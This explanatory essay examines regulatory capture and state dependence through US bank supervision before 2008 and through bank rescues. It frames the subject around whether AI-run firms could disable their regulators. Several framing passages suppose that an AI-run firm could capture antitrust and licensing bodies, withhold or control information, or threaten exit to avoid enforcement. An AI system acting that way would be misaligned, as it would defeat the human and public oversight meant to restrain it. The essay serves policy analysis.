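# Regulatory capture and state dependence: could firms run by AI disable their own regulators?

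## How a firm could disable its regulator: capture and dependence

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns a regulator's decisions away from the public interest. State dependence is a state's reliance on a firm for revenue, defence, infrastructure or economic stability, which means that enforcing the law against the firm would also hurt the state. Scholars have written about capture since the 1950s, at first mainly in relation to railways. Dependence is a familiar worry about large banks and, more recently, technology companies. Either can leave a rule in place that nobody is willing to enforce, so both matter to the newer question of whether the law could restrain a company run by AI systems.

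An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main business decisions, whoever owns it. Apart from some trials, no such firm exists, so regulators have not been tested against one. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, describes how one might arise. Where a computer can work out the right decision, owners gain little by paying a manager to use judgement, so they can spin that activity off into a separate entity that follows detailed instructions in its charter or a contract. Machines could then take over the monitoring as well. The paper predicts full automation without human oversight only in certain domains, and only eventually.

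Existing law can limit the growth of a firm run by AI, but only if officials apply it. Antitrust authorities can block a merger or break a company up, licensing bodies can keep it out of a trade, and capital rules, which make banks fund themselves partly with their owners' money, slow expansion on borrowed money. These limits are the usual reply when people fear that such a firm would pursue growth without end.

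### What capture is

The modern theory starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Most people now trace the idea of regulatory capture to this article, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

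Capture happens because the few who gain from a policy have more reason to fight over it than the many who pay for it. One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost buyers of petroleum products at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people, and hardly anyone will study oil policy, let alone change their vote, over $25. The refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, half of what the quota cost the public. But far fewer parties shared that gain, so each had good reason to fight for it. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded opponents, and the voters who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards aren't grateful enough to get him elected.

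Stigler also explained that an industry would rather have rules that keep competitors out than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence since Stigler and is the source of two definitions of capture. In the broad one, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". In the narrow one, as *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases it, regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. The broad definition is too wide here because it includes a company that persuades a regulator to drop a plainly bad rule.

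Later definitions deal with this by bringing in the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation moving "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

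Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong otherwise. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If capture destroys 3 of the benefits, the rule is still worth having, but if it destroys 7, the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Carpenter and Moss call capture corrosive when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler mostly had the opposite in mind, with firms using regulation to keep out rivals, but in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably more common. An AI-run firm bent on growth could use both kinds, corrosive capture to weaken the antitrust authority and Stigler's kind to get a licensing rule just strict enough to keep its rivals out.

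### The channels

Money is the most obvious channel. Stigler wrote that an industry must give a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources, which include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectured that legislators take much of their reward outside politics. This would explain why so many of them are lawyers, since any company can hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. Much of this money is meant to influence the people who write the statute, and an agency can do little to correct a statute that favours the industry. Moss and Carpenter judge that explicit purchase of regulators is probably the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges are far more typical.

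Information is harder to police, because regulators have to learn how an industry works and the industry itself knows best. A firm can hold back what would hurt it, or overwhelm officials with more material than they can read. *Law Proofing the Future* puts AI among the sectors most prone to capture for similar reasons, because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But dependence on industry information can look like capture without being capture. Moss and Carpenter cite a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest still make decisions that favour industry, because the subject is complex and only industry understands it. In some cases that may be the best result available, better than a ban or no rule at all. Tai, in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*,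 discusses another model in which a group may produce more useful information because it has some chance of swaying the regulator.

The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, lets a firm influence officials through their career prospects. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may offer a future job instead of a bribe because a bribe is secret, while a former official in a well-paid industry post shows everyone still in office that the firm rewards leniency. In their model, it is usually more efficient to allow or forbid such moves depending on what the regulator reported than to ban them all. Their account is theoretical, and researchers who study data on actual careers disagree about how much the public should worry, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

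The last channel is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry every day come to share its views, and may not notice, because they sincerely believe that they serve the public. The idea goes back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission grew, he wrote, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023), an ethnographic study of how digital trade rules were made, argues that capture has a cultural side which older theories miss.

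Threats do not fit neatly under any of these. An official may want to act but hold back for fear of political or legal retaliation, which Carpenter and Moss distinguish from an implicit bribe. A firm's threat to leave the country or stop supplying it involves dependence as much as capture.

### What would show capture

Industry influence alone is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that no company pushed for. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and often desirable, since it gives officials knowledge they lack. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was already captured.

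Carpenter and Moss set a three-part standard for proving regulatory capture. Suppose a bank lobbies its supervisor, which then loosens a capital rule. To call this capture, an investigator must first give an account of what the public interest required, clear enough to be refuted. Second, the investigator must show that the rule moved away from the public interest and towards the bank's. Third, the investigator must show that the bank intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. In practice this means evidence such as successive drafts of the rule, records of meetings and the bank's own plans, along with some reason to think the rule would otherwise have stayed the same.

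Neither a firm's motive nor its gain meets this standard. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, observes that the costly bank rules of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large banks may well have benefited, but that alone does not show that they designed the rules.

Famous cases look weaker by this measure. Olney's letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted the railways would control their commission, though writers have quoted it for decades as proof that they did. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations. Moss and a co-author re-examined the record and found no sign that the broadcasters had tried to influence the decision, which every major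 interest group, including listeners, supported. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the airlines' own part hard to prove.

Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too strict, since firms seldom write down that they intend to harm the public. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false alarms are the bigger problem at present. Their requirement of intent is also hard to apply to an AI-run firm, where there may be no executive who formed the plan. The definition in Wei and colleagues suits that case better, because it requires only that the influence produced the outcome.

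Dal Bó wrote in 2006 that the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter thought this still broadly correct some years later. They estimate that some weak capture exists almost everywhere and that strong capture is rare. People also cite capture as a reason not to regulate, including in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture, which it says need not be corrupt, among the objections to a central AI regulator. It also warns of pressure from the other side, from professions such as law and medicine that AI threatens. A firm that practises corrosive capture would benefit from having no regulator. If most capture is weak, the risk of capture is a better reason to design the agency carefully than to have none.

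### Dependence

Capture changes what officials want, what they believe, or what happens to them if they act. Dependence can stop them from acting without changing any of these. A finance minister may see the harm clearly and owe the firm no favours, yet hold back because the firm pays a large share of the country's taxes. The firm may have reached that position just by selling a good product, without lobbying anyone.

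Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024. They argue that such reliance could let AI firms deter strict oversight merely by threatening to relocate. They present this as a possibility and name no rule that Singapore dropped, so the example shows only that Singapore is exposed to such pressure.

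A simple condition makes the logic easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and only their proportions matter. Officials enforce a rule against a firm when

H > E + p × L

Here H is the harm that enforcement prevents, as the officials value it, and E is the cost of enforcing. L is what the state loses if the firm fails or stops supplying it, and p is the chance that enforcement causes this. Suppose H is 10, E is 1 and p is 0.05. If L is 100, the expected cost of enforcement, E + pL, is 1 + 5 = 6, which is less than 10, so the officials enforce. If L is 400, the expected cost is 1 + 20 = 21, so they do not, even though the firm's conduct is just as harmful. The expected cost equals H when L is 180, since 1 + 0.05 × 180 = 10.

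| Situation | H | E | L | E + p × L | Do officials enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state could replace the firm fairly easily | 10 | 1 | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| The state depends on the firm | 10 | 1 | 400 | 21 | No |
| Replaceable firm, but officials see half the harm | 5 | 1 | 100 | 6 | No |
| Replaceable firm, but enforcement is slow and expensive | 10 | 6 | 100 | 11 | No |
| Dependent state finds other suppliers for most of its needs | 10 | 1 | 150 | 8.5 | Yes |

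Capture changes the first two terms, H and E. Slanted information and a shared outlook lower H by leading officials to underestimate the harm. Money can raise E if it persuades legislators to deny the agency enough staff. The hope of an industry job raises E for individual officials, because strictness would hurt their own prospects. Dependence raises L, whether the loss would come from the firm leaving or from it collapsing, as with the banks that governments rescued in 2008.

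The effects of capture and dependence also add up. Suppose mild capture has lowered H from 10 to 7. With L at 100, the officials still enforce, since the cost is 6. If there is no capture but L has risen to 150, they also enforce, since the cost of 8.5 is less than the harm of 10. If both happen, they stop, because 8.5 is more than 7. Someone who looked for only one of the two would find a little of it and could not explain the lack of enforcement.

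The chance p is the officials' own estimate, so a bluff can be as effective as a real plan. Once L is 400, believing there is a one-in-forty chance of losing the firm is enough to stop them (1 + 400/40 = 11).

L is lower the more quickly and cheaply the state could replace what the firm supplies. A small company that makes a part nobody else can make may therefore have a much higher L than a huge company with three competent rivals. A state can lower L in advance by keeping a second supplier in business, spreading its tax base, or building some capacity of its own.

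States also have tools to influence p. Singh and Reuel list many, including fines, antitrust suits, export controls, and access to chips and the electricity grid. The grid matters because AI companies need so much power. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the present amount. A firm that cannot easily find enough electricity elsewhere can less credibly threaten to leave. But a state that cut the power would cause the loss it fears, so this tool is better for discouraging exit than for punishing misconduct.

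The condition treats enforcement as one decision, but a government that backs down once teaches other firms to expect the same, and a government that cannot risk breaking up a company may still be able to fine it, with a much smaller p. The condition also shows how dependence differs from capture. If L really is 400, officials who hold back over a harm of 10 may be making the right choice for the public, and under the three-part test they would rightly not count as captured. Any mistake came earlier, while L was still under 180 and a second supplier might have been cheap to arrange.

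## Bank supervision in the United States before 2008

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated American thrifts, which are savings banks that must keep most of their assets in mortgages. Congress created it in 1989 after a wave of thrift failures. After another wave, the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, closed the agency and gave its work to a different regulator from July 2011, as HousingWire reported. OTS supervised Washington Mutual (WaMu) and IndyMac, whose collapses were the largest and third-largest US bank failures at the time. It also supervised Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, for the 18 months before the company avoided bankruptcy by selling itself to Bank of America. Investigators later read the agency's files and emails, so there is unusually good evidence of what its officials knew while they held back from acting.

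American banks could choose their regulator by choosing a charter, or operating licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts. They were the only two federal bank regulators funded by fees from the institutions they oversaw, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Either agency lost fee income when an institution it supervised switched to a charter under another regulator.

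WaMu, with over $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution under OTS. It supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's fee income from 2003 to 2008, according to *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a report by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. This is dependence on a small scale. If WaMu had moved to the OCC, OTS would have lost more than a tenth of its fee income, but the United States would have lost nothing.

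### What OTS knew about Washington Mutual

In 2005 WaMu's managers moved the bank away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages and towards riskier ones. They estimated that WaMu would earn a margin of 1.5 percent when it sold a subprime loan, one made to a borrower with a poor credit record, against 0.19 percent for a fixed-rate loan. WaMu also made many option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less each month than the interest they owed, with the unpaid interest added to their debt. At the end of 2007 the debt was growing on 84 percent of these loans by value. On nearly three-quarters of them, WaMu had accepted the borrower's stated income without proof.

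From 2003 to 2008, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) gave Washington Mutual (WaMu) 545 findings and repeatedly criticised its checks on home loans. They spent 17,825 hours on the 2003 examination and more than 31,000 on each of the two that began in 2007. In 2005 they warned in writing that market conditions might be hiding credit risk. WaMu made almost $618 billion of home loans between 2005 and 2007, while the warnings continued.

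Despite this, OTS rated WaMu 2, meaning fundamentally sound, every year from 2001 to 2007. The rating scale runs from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 and is called CAMELS, after the areas it covers, such as capital, asset quality and management. OTS cut the rating to 3 in February 2008, when the losses had already begun, and to 4 on 18 September, a week before it closed the bank. It never took formal enforcement action over WaMu's soundness, and Senate investigators found that OTS officials had not even discussed doing so before 2008.

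When the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General asked examiners why they had not lowered Washington Mutual's rating sooner, they answered that the bank was making money and borrowers were paying, so a lower rating would have been hard to justify. The Office of Thrift Supervision's own handbook instructed examiners not to accept this argument where a bank had a high exposure to credit risk, even if its loans were profitable and its recent losses were low.

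WaMu helped shape the two informal measures that OTS took against it in 2008. The bank's regulatory relations officer drafted the first, a board resolution. Two regional managers at OTS objected that it required no specific corrections, but the director of the Western Region approved it anyway. The second was a memorandum of understanding, a written promise to fix the problems. WaMu asked OTS to drop a clause that required an outside review of how well the board supervised the bank. OTS agreed, although its examiners had criticised the board for years, and signed the memorandum on 7 September, 18 days before the bank failed.

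WaMu also controlled much of what OTS could see. At other thrifts, OTS kept its own record of whether managers had corrected each problem, but at WaMu it relied on the bank's database, and in 2006 WaMu stopped marking which findings were repeats. In a worse case, WaMu's internal investigators reviewed loans from two busy California offices in 2005 and found fraudulent information in 83 percent of the sample from one and 58 percent from the other, but nobody told OTS. OTS ordered an inquiry only in 2007, after a mortgage insurer had refused to cover loans from the lead loan officer at one of the offices. WaMu then resisted handing over the report, claiming legal privilege.

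In 2006 the federal banking agencies negotiated joint guidance on exotic mortgages, and OTS argued for looser standards than the other agencies wanted, partly using figures from WaMu. OTS lost most of that argument, and the final text told banks to check that a borrower could repay at the full interest rate, not just the introductory one. But OTS then gave its thrifts extra time to comply. WaMu's staff had calculated that the new test could cut its option-mortgage lending by a third, and in March 2007 its chief enterprise risk officer advised waiting until regulators or bad publicity forced a change. A month later the FDIC asked to check WaMu's loan files against the guidance, and OTS refused.

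### Whether this was capture

The delayed guidance comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard. The agencies had jointly written down what the public interest required, OTS departed from it, and WaMu's internal advice shows that the bank wanted the delay to protect its lending. The evidence is weakest on causation. OTS officials had their own reasons for defending these loans, which they thought they understood better than anyone, and they gave their other thrifts the same extra time. They might have allowed the delay even if WaMu had never lobbied them.

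The fees are the obvious motive for OTS's leniency, and several people raised them when Senate investigators asked about it. James Vanasek, WaMu's chief risk officer in 2004 and 2005, speculated about whether the agency could have survived losing WaMu. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said only that the fees, and the fear that WaMu would change its charter, may have made OTS more lenient.

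There is better evidence that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and Washington Mutual (WaMu) shared an outlook. In a 2007 email John Reich, the director of OTS, called WaMu "my largest constituent", which he later explained as a habit of speech from his years on Capitol Hill. In July 2008 he emailed WaMu's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, to tell him that he had decided on the memorandum of understanding, and apologised for telling him by email. He added that anyone looking over their shoulders would probably be surprised that OTS did not already have one in place. The official in charge of the 2006 examination feared that his team would lose credibility with the bank if it pressed some points. A WaMu risk officer who had also worked under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Canadian regulator found OTS much more tolerant than either.

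Many junior examiners did not share this outlook. One wrote after the failure that superiors had edited out critical comments and accurate predictions. Another had called WaMu's office for dealing with regulators "a joke" whose purpose was to give them the bare minimum. If WaMu captured OTS, it captured the managers, who decided what happened to the examiners' findings.

The FDIC provides a rough check on the fee explanation, because it did not depend on WaMu's money. From 2003 to 2006 it collected no insurance premiums from the bank, since the law did not let it charge institutions in the safest category. Its analysts had recorded rising risk at WaMu since 2004, yet the FDIC did not challenge the rating of 2 before 2008 either, for the similar reason that the risks had not yet turned into losses. In the summer of 2008 the FDIC pressed for a 4, and OTS resisted until the bank's last week.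 The fees, or the closeness between the managements of OTS and WaMu, may therefore help explain the final months, but the earlier leniency probably had another cause as well.

### Countrywide's new regulator

Countrywide showed that a large lender could leave its regulator. In March 2007 OTS approved its application to turn its national bank into a thrift (Office of Thrift Supervision, *OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets involved at $88.9 billion and described the move as a win for OTS and a loss for the OCC and the Federal Reserve. It also reported that some people considered OTS the more tolerant supervisor.

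The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group for borrowers, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that OTS and the OCC had both come to see banks as customers, and avoided any step that might lead a bank to move to the other agency and take its fees with it. That is plausible, and it would mean that regulators were more lenient even with banks that never switched, because those banks could leave. But Countrywide's move to OTS is weak evidence for it. The OCC had taken no public enforcement action against the company, so Countrywide was not escaping any punishment that outsiders could see. It had also been loosening its lending standards since 2005, so much of the damage happened before OTS took over.

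### The backdated capital at IndyMac

IndyMac, another large mortgage lender, wanted a favour that was easy to measure. A bank counted as well capitalised if its capital was at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank below that ratio needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which is money that intermediaries place with banks in bulk. In the spring of 2008 IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections to the bank's accounts for the quarter ending 31 March, which would have pushed the ratio below 10 percent.

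On 9 May IndyMac's parent company put $50 million into the bank. In a conference call that day with the auditor and OTS's Western Region director, the bank's chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record new capital as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed to $18 million, just enough to bring its capital ratio back above the threshold, without asking for supporting documents. The auditor accepted the entry because OTS had. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), the source of these details, concluded that the backdating broke accounting rules. IndyMac failed on 11 July, at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

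The $18 million was small beside that loss, but it mattered because falling below the 10 percent line would have brought in the FDIC, and one official's consent kept it out. According to ProPublica's account of the inspector general's report, OTS should have classed IndyMac as a troubled institution by the month in which he gave that consent. An OTS spokesman played the matter down, telling International Business Times that the transactions would have been acceptable if the parent companies' promises to pay had been on file, so that the matter came down to "a piece of paper in a file". OTS nevertheless removed the director from his post, and he later retired.

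IndyMac's chief executive asked for the backdating and got it, which makes this a stronger case of industry influence than anything at WaMu. The director's reason for agreeing is unknown. He may have wanted to please the bank or to avoid a failure on his watch, and the other cases point to the second motive. OTS reviewed the reports that thrifts had amended in the year to September 2008. Among the 82 that now showed more capital, it found five more cases of backdating. In one, the agency's senior deputy director ordered the backdating, although a regional official had pointed out that the paperwork did not exist. In another, OTS objected, the thrift went ahead anyway, and OTS let the entry stand. It made only one of the five restate its accounts. A regulator that offers a weak bank a favour unasked is probably protecting itself, since a failure would count against it too.

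### Weak powers and wrong beliefs

Some evidence supports a different explanation, that supervisors lacked the tools. No federal rule forbade lending against unverified income. The 2006 guidance was not a regulation enforceable in court, and OTS told WaMu that the text mostly used "should" rather than "must". OTS's standards for sampling loans were ten years old. The law required supervisors to step in when a bank's capital fell too low, but WaMu counted as well capitalised until the day it closed.

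The FDIC had the least power to act. Under an agreement between the agencies, it had to show that a bank was high-risk before it could send in its own examiners, but it needed those examiners to find out whether the bank was high-risk. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), however, needed no one's permission, and its own policy called for formal action against a bank that kept breaking its promises to improve. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, rejected the excuse that regulators lacked power. Its 2011 report concluded that they had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it.

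Mistaken beliefs explain more. Examiners at the FDIC said later that nobody could have predicted how suddenly investors would stop buying mortgages. That is partly true, but the FDIC had already reported in 2005 that WaMu's loans might suffer in a downturn. Supervisors foresaw trouble but misjudged its size. They also paid less attention to the loans that WaMu sold, because the losses would fall on someone else. From 2000 to 2007 WaMu turned about $77 billion of subprime loans into securities, and neither OTS nor the FDIC thought it was its job to stop bad ones from reaching the market. The industry gained from that narrow view, but this doesn't prove that the industry led supervisors to adopt it.

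After 17 reviews of failed institutions, Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told the Senate that lax enforcement was "not unique to OTS", the Office of Thrift Supervision. If regulators with other sources of income were also lax, fees from the supervised banks cannot fully explain the problem.

### Lobbying, leniency and careers in the data

Case files cannot settle whether WaMu's treatment was typical or what would have happened without its influence. Economists have tried to answer these questions with data on many banks.

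Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2012), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched American lenders' lobbying disclosures with records of the mortgages they made between 2000 and 2007. Lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold off a faster-growing share of them and expanded more quickly. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their mortgages in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. These are correlations, and the lobbying may not have caused the risk-taking, because a lender that already plans to take risks has more reason to lobby against restrictions.

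Lobbying might also protect a bank once supervisors have found a problem. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), Thomas Lambert found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to open an enforcement action against an American commercial or savings bank that lobbied than against a similar bank that didn't.

Lambert found that the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than their peers, which counts against the innocent explanation for lighter enforcement, that these banks were safer or had told regulators something useful. He also used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the part of the lobbying caused by an outside factor unrelated to the bank's conduct. This is better evidence of causation than a raw correlation, but it depends on the assumption that the outside factor affects enforcement only through lobbying, which no test can fully confirm.

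*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has the cleanest design. It compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same state-chartered banks under the same rules. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks, on a timetable the bank does not choose, so the difference between their ratings is caused by which agency does the rating. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

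The study's second finding, that leniency went with more bank failures, is a correlation, and so is its explanation of why state examiners were more lenient. They seem to have given more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, to have had fewer resources. The researchers looked for evidence that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks, and found none. A regulator can thus be lenient for years, and harm the public, without having been bought. State examiners' concern for the local economy may still reflect dependence, since a harsh rating can reduce lending nearby.

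*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) casts doubt on the idea that officials go easy on banks that might hire them. The study used publicly posted CVs to follow the careers of bank regulators and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect more to leave after quiet periods. The researchers suggest that strict and complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns staff flows in general, so it could miss a few important officials who did trade favours.

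The other study, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the evidence fitted the idea that lawyers who hope for a private job try to show how good they are at winning. For lawyers based in Washington, however, some of the evidence pointed to softer treatment. Lawyers did not move to private jobs at random, so the tougher results may partly reflect more able lawyers, who would have won more cases and attracted more offers anyway.

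These two findings do not refute the model of De Chiara and Schwarz, in which a visible job offer replaces the bribe. A bank examiner works in secret, and so may have less to gain from being known as strict than a trial lawyer, who can show skill by winning in public. But the findings do mean that we cannot infer leniency from an official's later move into the industry. A former OTS regulator went to work for WaMu, but he appears in the Senate report only because a newspaper quoted his opinion that OTS was the softest of the federal bank regulators.

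### Which channels need human officials

Job offers and pressure inside the agency work only on officials who have careers to think about. In 2006 the examiner in charge at WaMu sent his superior a long email pleading for patience with the bank, and ended it by joking that he hoped not to be fired. Capture through a shared outlook also requires people, but they needn't be ambitious. Nothing in Reich's emails suggests that he wanted anything from WaMu beyond good relations.

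Fees, by contrast, affect the agency's budget, so they would matter even if every examiner were incorruptible. A firm can use them as leverage wherever it is allowed to choose its regulator. Lobbying of the kind that Igan and Lambert measured requires money and somebody in government who will listen, but a firm can control information without either. WaMu maintained the list of its own failings, supplied figures for the debate over the rules and withheld the evidence of fraud. Each of these would have misled an automated examiner at least as easily as a human one. Several years of good profits were perhaps WaMu's best protection, and they required no influence.

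An AI-run firm could do all of this without hiring former regulators, though it might also influence regulators with job offers. A ban on moving from OTS to the banks it supervised would not have changed WaMu's fees, database or profits.

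## Banks too big to fail or to prosecute

A bank is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to rescue it. Governments have rescued some banks and let others fail. The American government closed Washington Mutual in September 2008 and sold the business to JPMorgan Chase the same day, and WaMu's bondholders took losses. A state's dependence on a bank's survival can weaken criminal law as well as supervision, because prosecutors may fear that charging the bank would bring it down.

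### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, grew by lending to companies. Its commercial and industrial loans rose from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of bank failures in that period. Its return on equity was among the highest of any large American bank, and regulators did little to slow its growth. Charles Partee, a governor of the Federal Reserve, explained that trying to hold back banks that were visibly making good money was "just not going to be acceptable". Examiners at WaMu gave much the same reason twenty years later.

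In July 1982 Penn Square, a small bank in Oklahoma, failed. It had made billions of dollars in speculative oil and gas loans, many of them nearly worthless, and Continental had bought $1 billion of them. By the journalist William Greider's account, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the OCC then recommended changes to Continental's directors, who refused. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, recalled their answer as "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". He added that it takes real gumption for a regulator to accept that responsibility when nobody knows what will happen.

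The regulators did not force out the top managers or stop the dividend, though in 1983 the bank signed a formal agreement to repair its lending and funding. Acting firmly in 1982 might not have saved the bank, since the Federal Reserve's general counsel thought most of the damage had already been done. But the directors were able to avoid tougher measures by reminding officials who would take the blame, without having to capture the regulators.

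Continental was unusually vulnerable to a run. Illinois law all but banned branches, so it had few ordinary customers, and by 1981 stable deposits made up just under 20 percent of the total. It borrowed much of the rest in large sums for short periods, increasingly from abroad. On 9 May 1984 Reuters asked the bank about rumours that it was heading for bankruptcy. Foreign depositors began to withdraw their money, and by 11 May Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace the lost funds. Over the weekend 16 banks put together a loan of $4.5 billion, but the run continued.

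Instead of rescuing Continental, the FDIC could legally have carried out a payoff, closing the bank, paying each depositor up to the insured limit of $100,000, and leaving everyone else to wait for a share of whatever the assets fetched. It had done this at Penn Square, and in 13 failures in 1983 and 1984 it had tried a gentler version that gave larger depositors part of their money at once. But at Continental it promised to protect every depositor and general creditor. It later bought $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital, took 80 percent of the ownership and replaced the top managers and the board. Shareholders lost nearly everything. In 1997 the FDIC estimated that the rescue had cost it about $1.1 billion.

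The regulators' greatest fear was that other banks would fail too. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental, and the FDIC counted 66 that had placed more than their entire equity there. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the count ignored both the insured $100,000 and what creditors would eventually recover. Isaac replied that the FDIC had never claimed all these banks would fail. He said that together they would probably have lost more than $1 billion, and that a long liquidation would have frozen their money. The staff were right about the arithmetic, but Isaac was right that frozen money mattered, because a bank can fail while it waits for money it will eventually get back.

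Regulators also feared for other large banks that looked weak. A week after the rescue, rumours about one of them, Manufacturers Hanover, cut its share price by 11 percent in a day. Stanley Silverberg, in another volume of the same history, adds as another reason that the FDIC had no way to pay off so many depositors in a reasonable time "without looking incompetent".

The head of the OCC then told Congress that regulators could not use a payoff for any of the 11 largest banks, so lenders knew where their money was safe. In 1991 Congress tried to undo this by requiring the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, unless two-thirds of its own board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, agreed that the whole system was at risk. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19 percent of failures and rescues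 before the law and in 62 percent from 1992 to 1994. But no very large bank failed in those years, so the figures show only that the FDIC became stricter with small and medium-sized ones.

### The rescues of 2008

The authorities first used the exception in the 1991 law in the autumn of 2008. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September after the authorities failed to find a buyer. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt could not repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, which many companies relied on for everyday borrowing. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities.

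The closure of WaMu alarmed the markets even though it followed the ordinary legal procedure. The next day, lenders and depositors began to leave Wachovia, a much larger bank. The authorities used the exception for the first time to support a sale of Wachovia to Citigroup, although Wells Fargo then bought it without that help. They used it again to guarantee new bank debt and to support Citigroup itself. Congress had meanwhile authorised $700 billion, and the Treasury set aside the first $125 billion for nine large banks.

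The FDIC could lawfully seize a bank that took deposits, as it had seized WaMu, so the government had an alternative to a bailout. But groups like Citigroup did much of their business through companies outside the FDIC's reach. Those companies could only go through ordinary bankruptcy, which had just gone badly at Lehman. Economists still disagree about how much of the panic Lehman's bankruptcy caused. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed part of the excuse for bailouts by letting the FDIC wind down a whole financial group.

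### Credit Suisse, 2023

Other countries passed laws giving regulators similar powers. Through this procedure, called resolution, regulators can take control of a failing bank, impose losses on its shareholders and bondholders, and keep its essential services running. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government, Credit Suisse became the first bank of global importance to face imminent resolution, on 19 March 2023.

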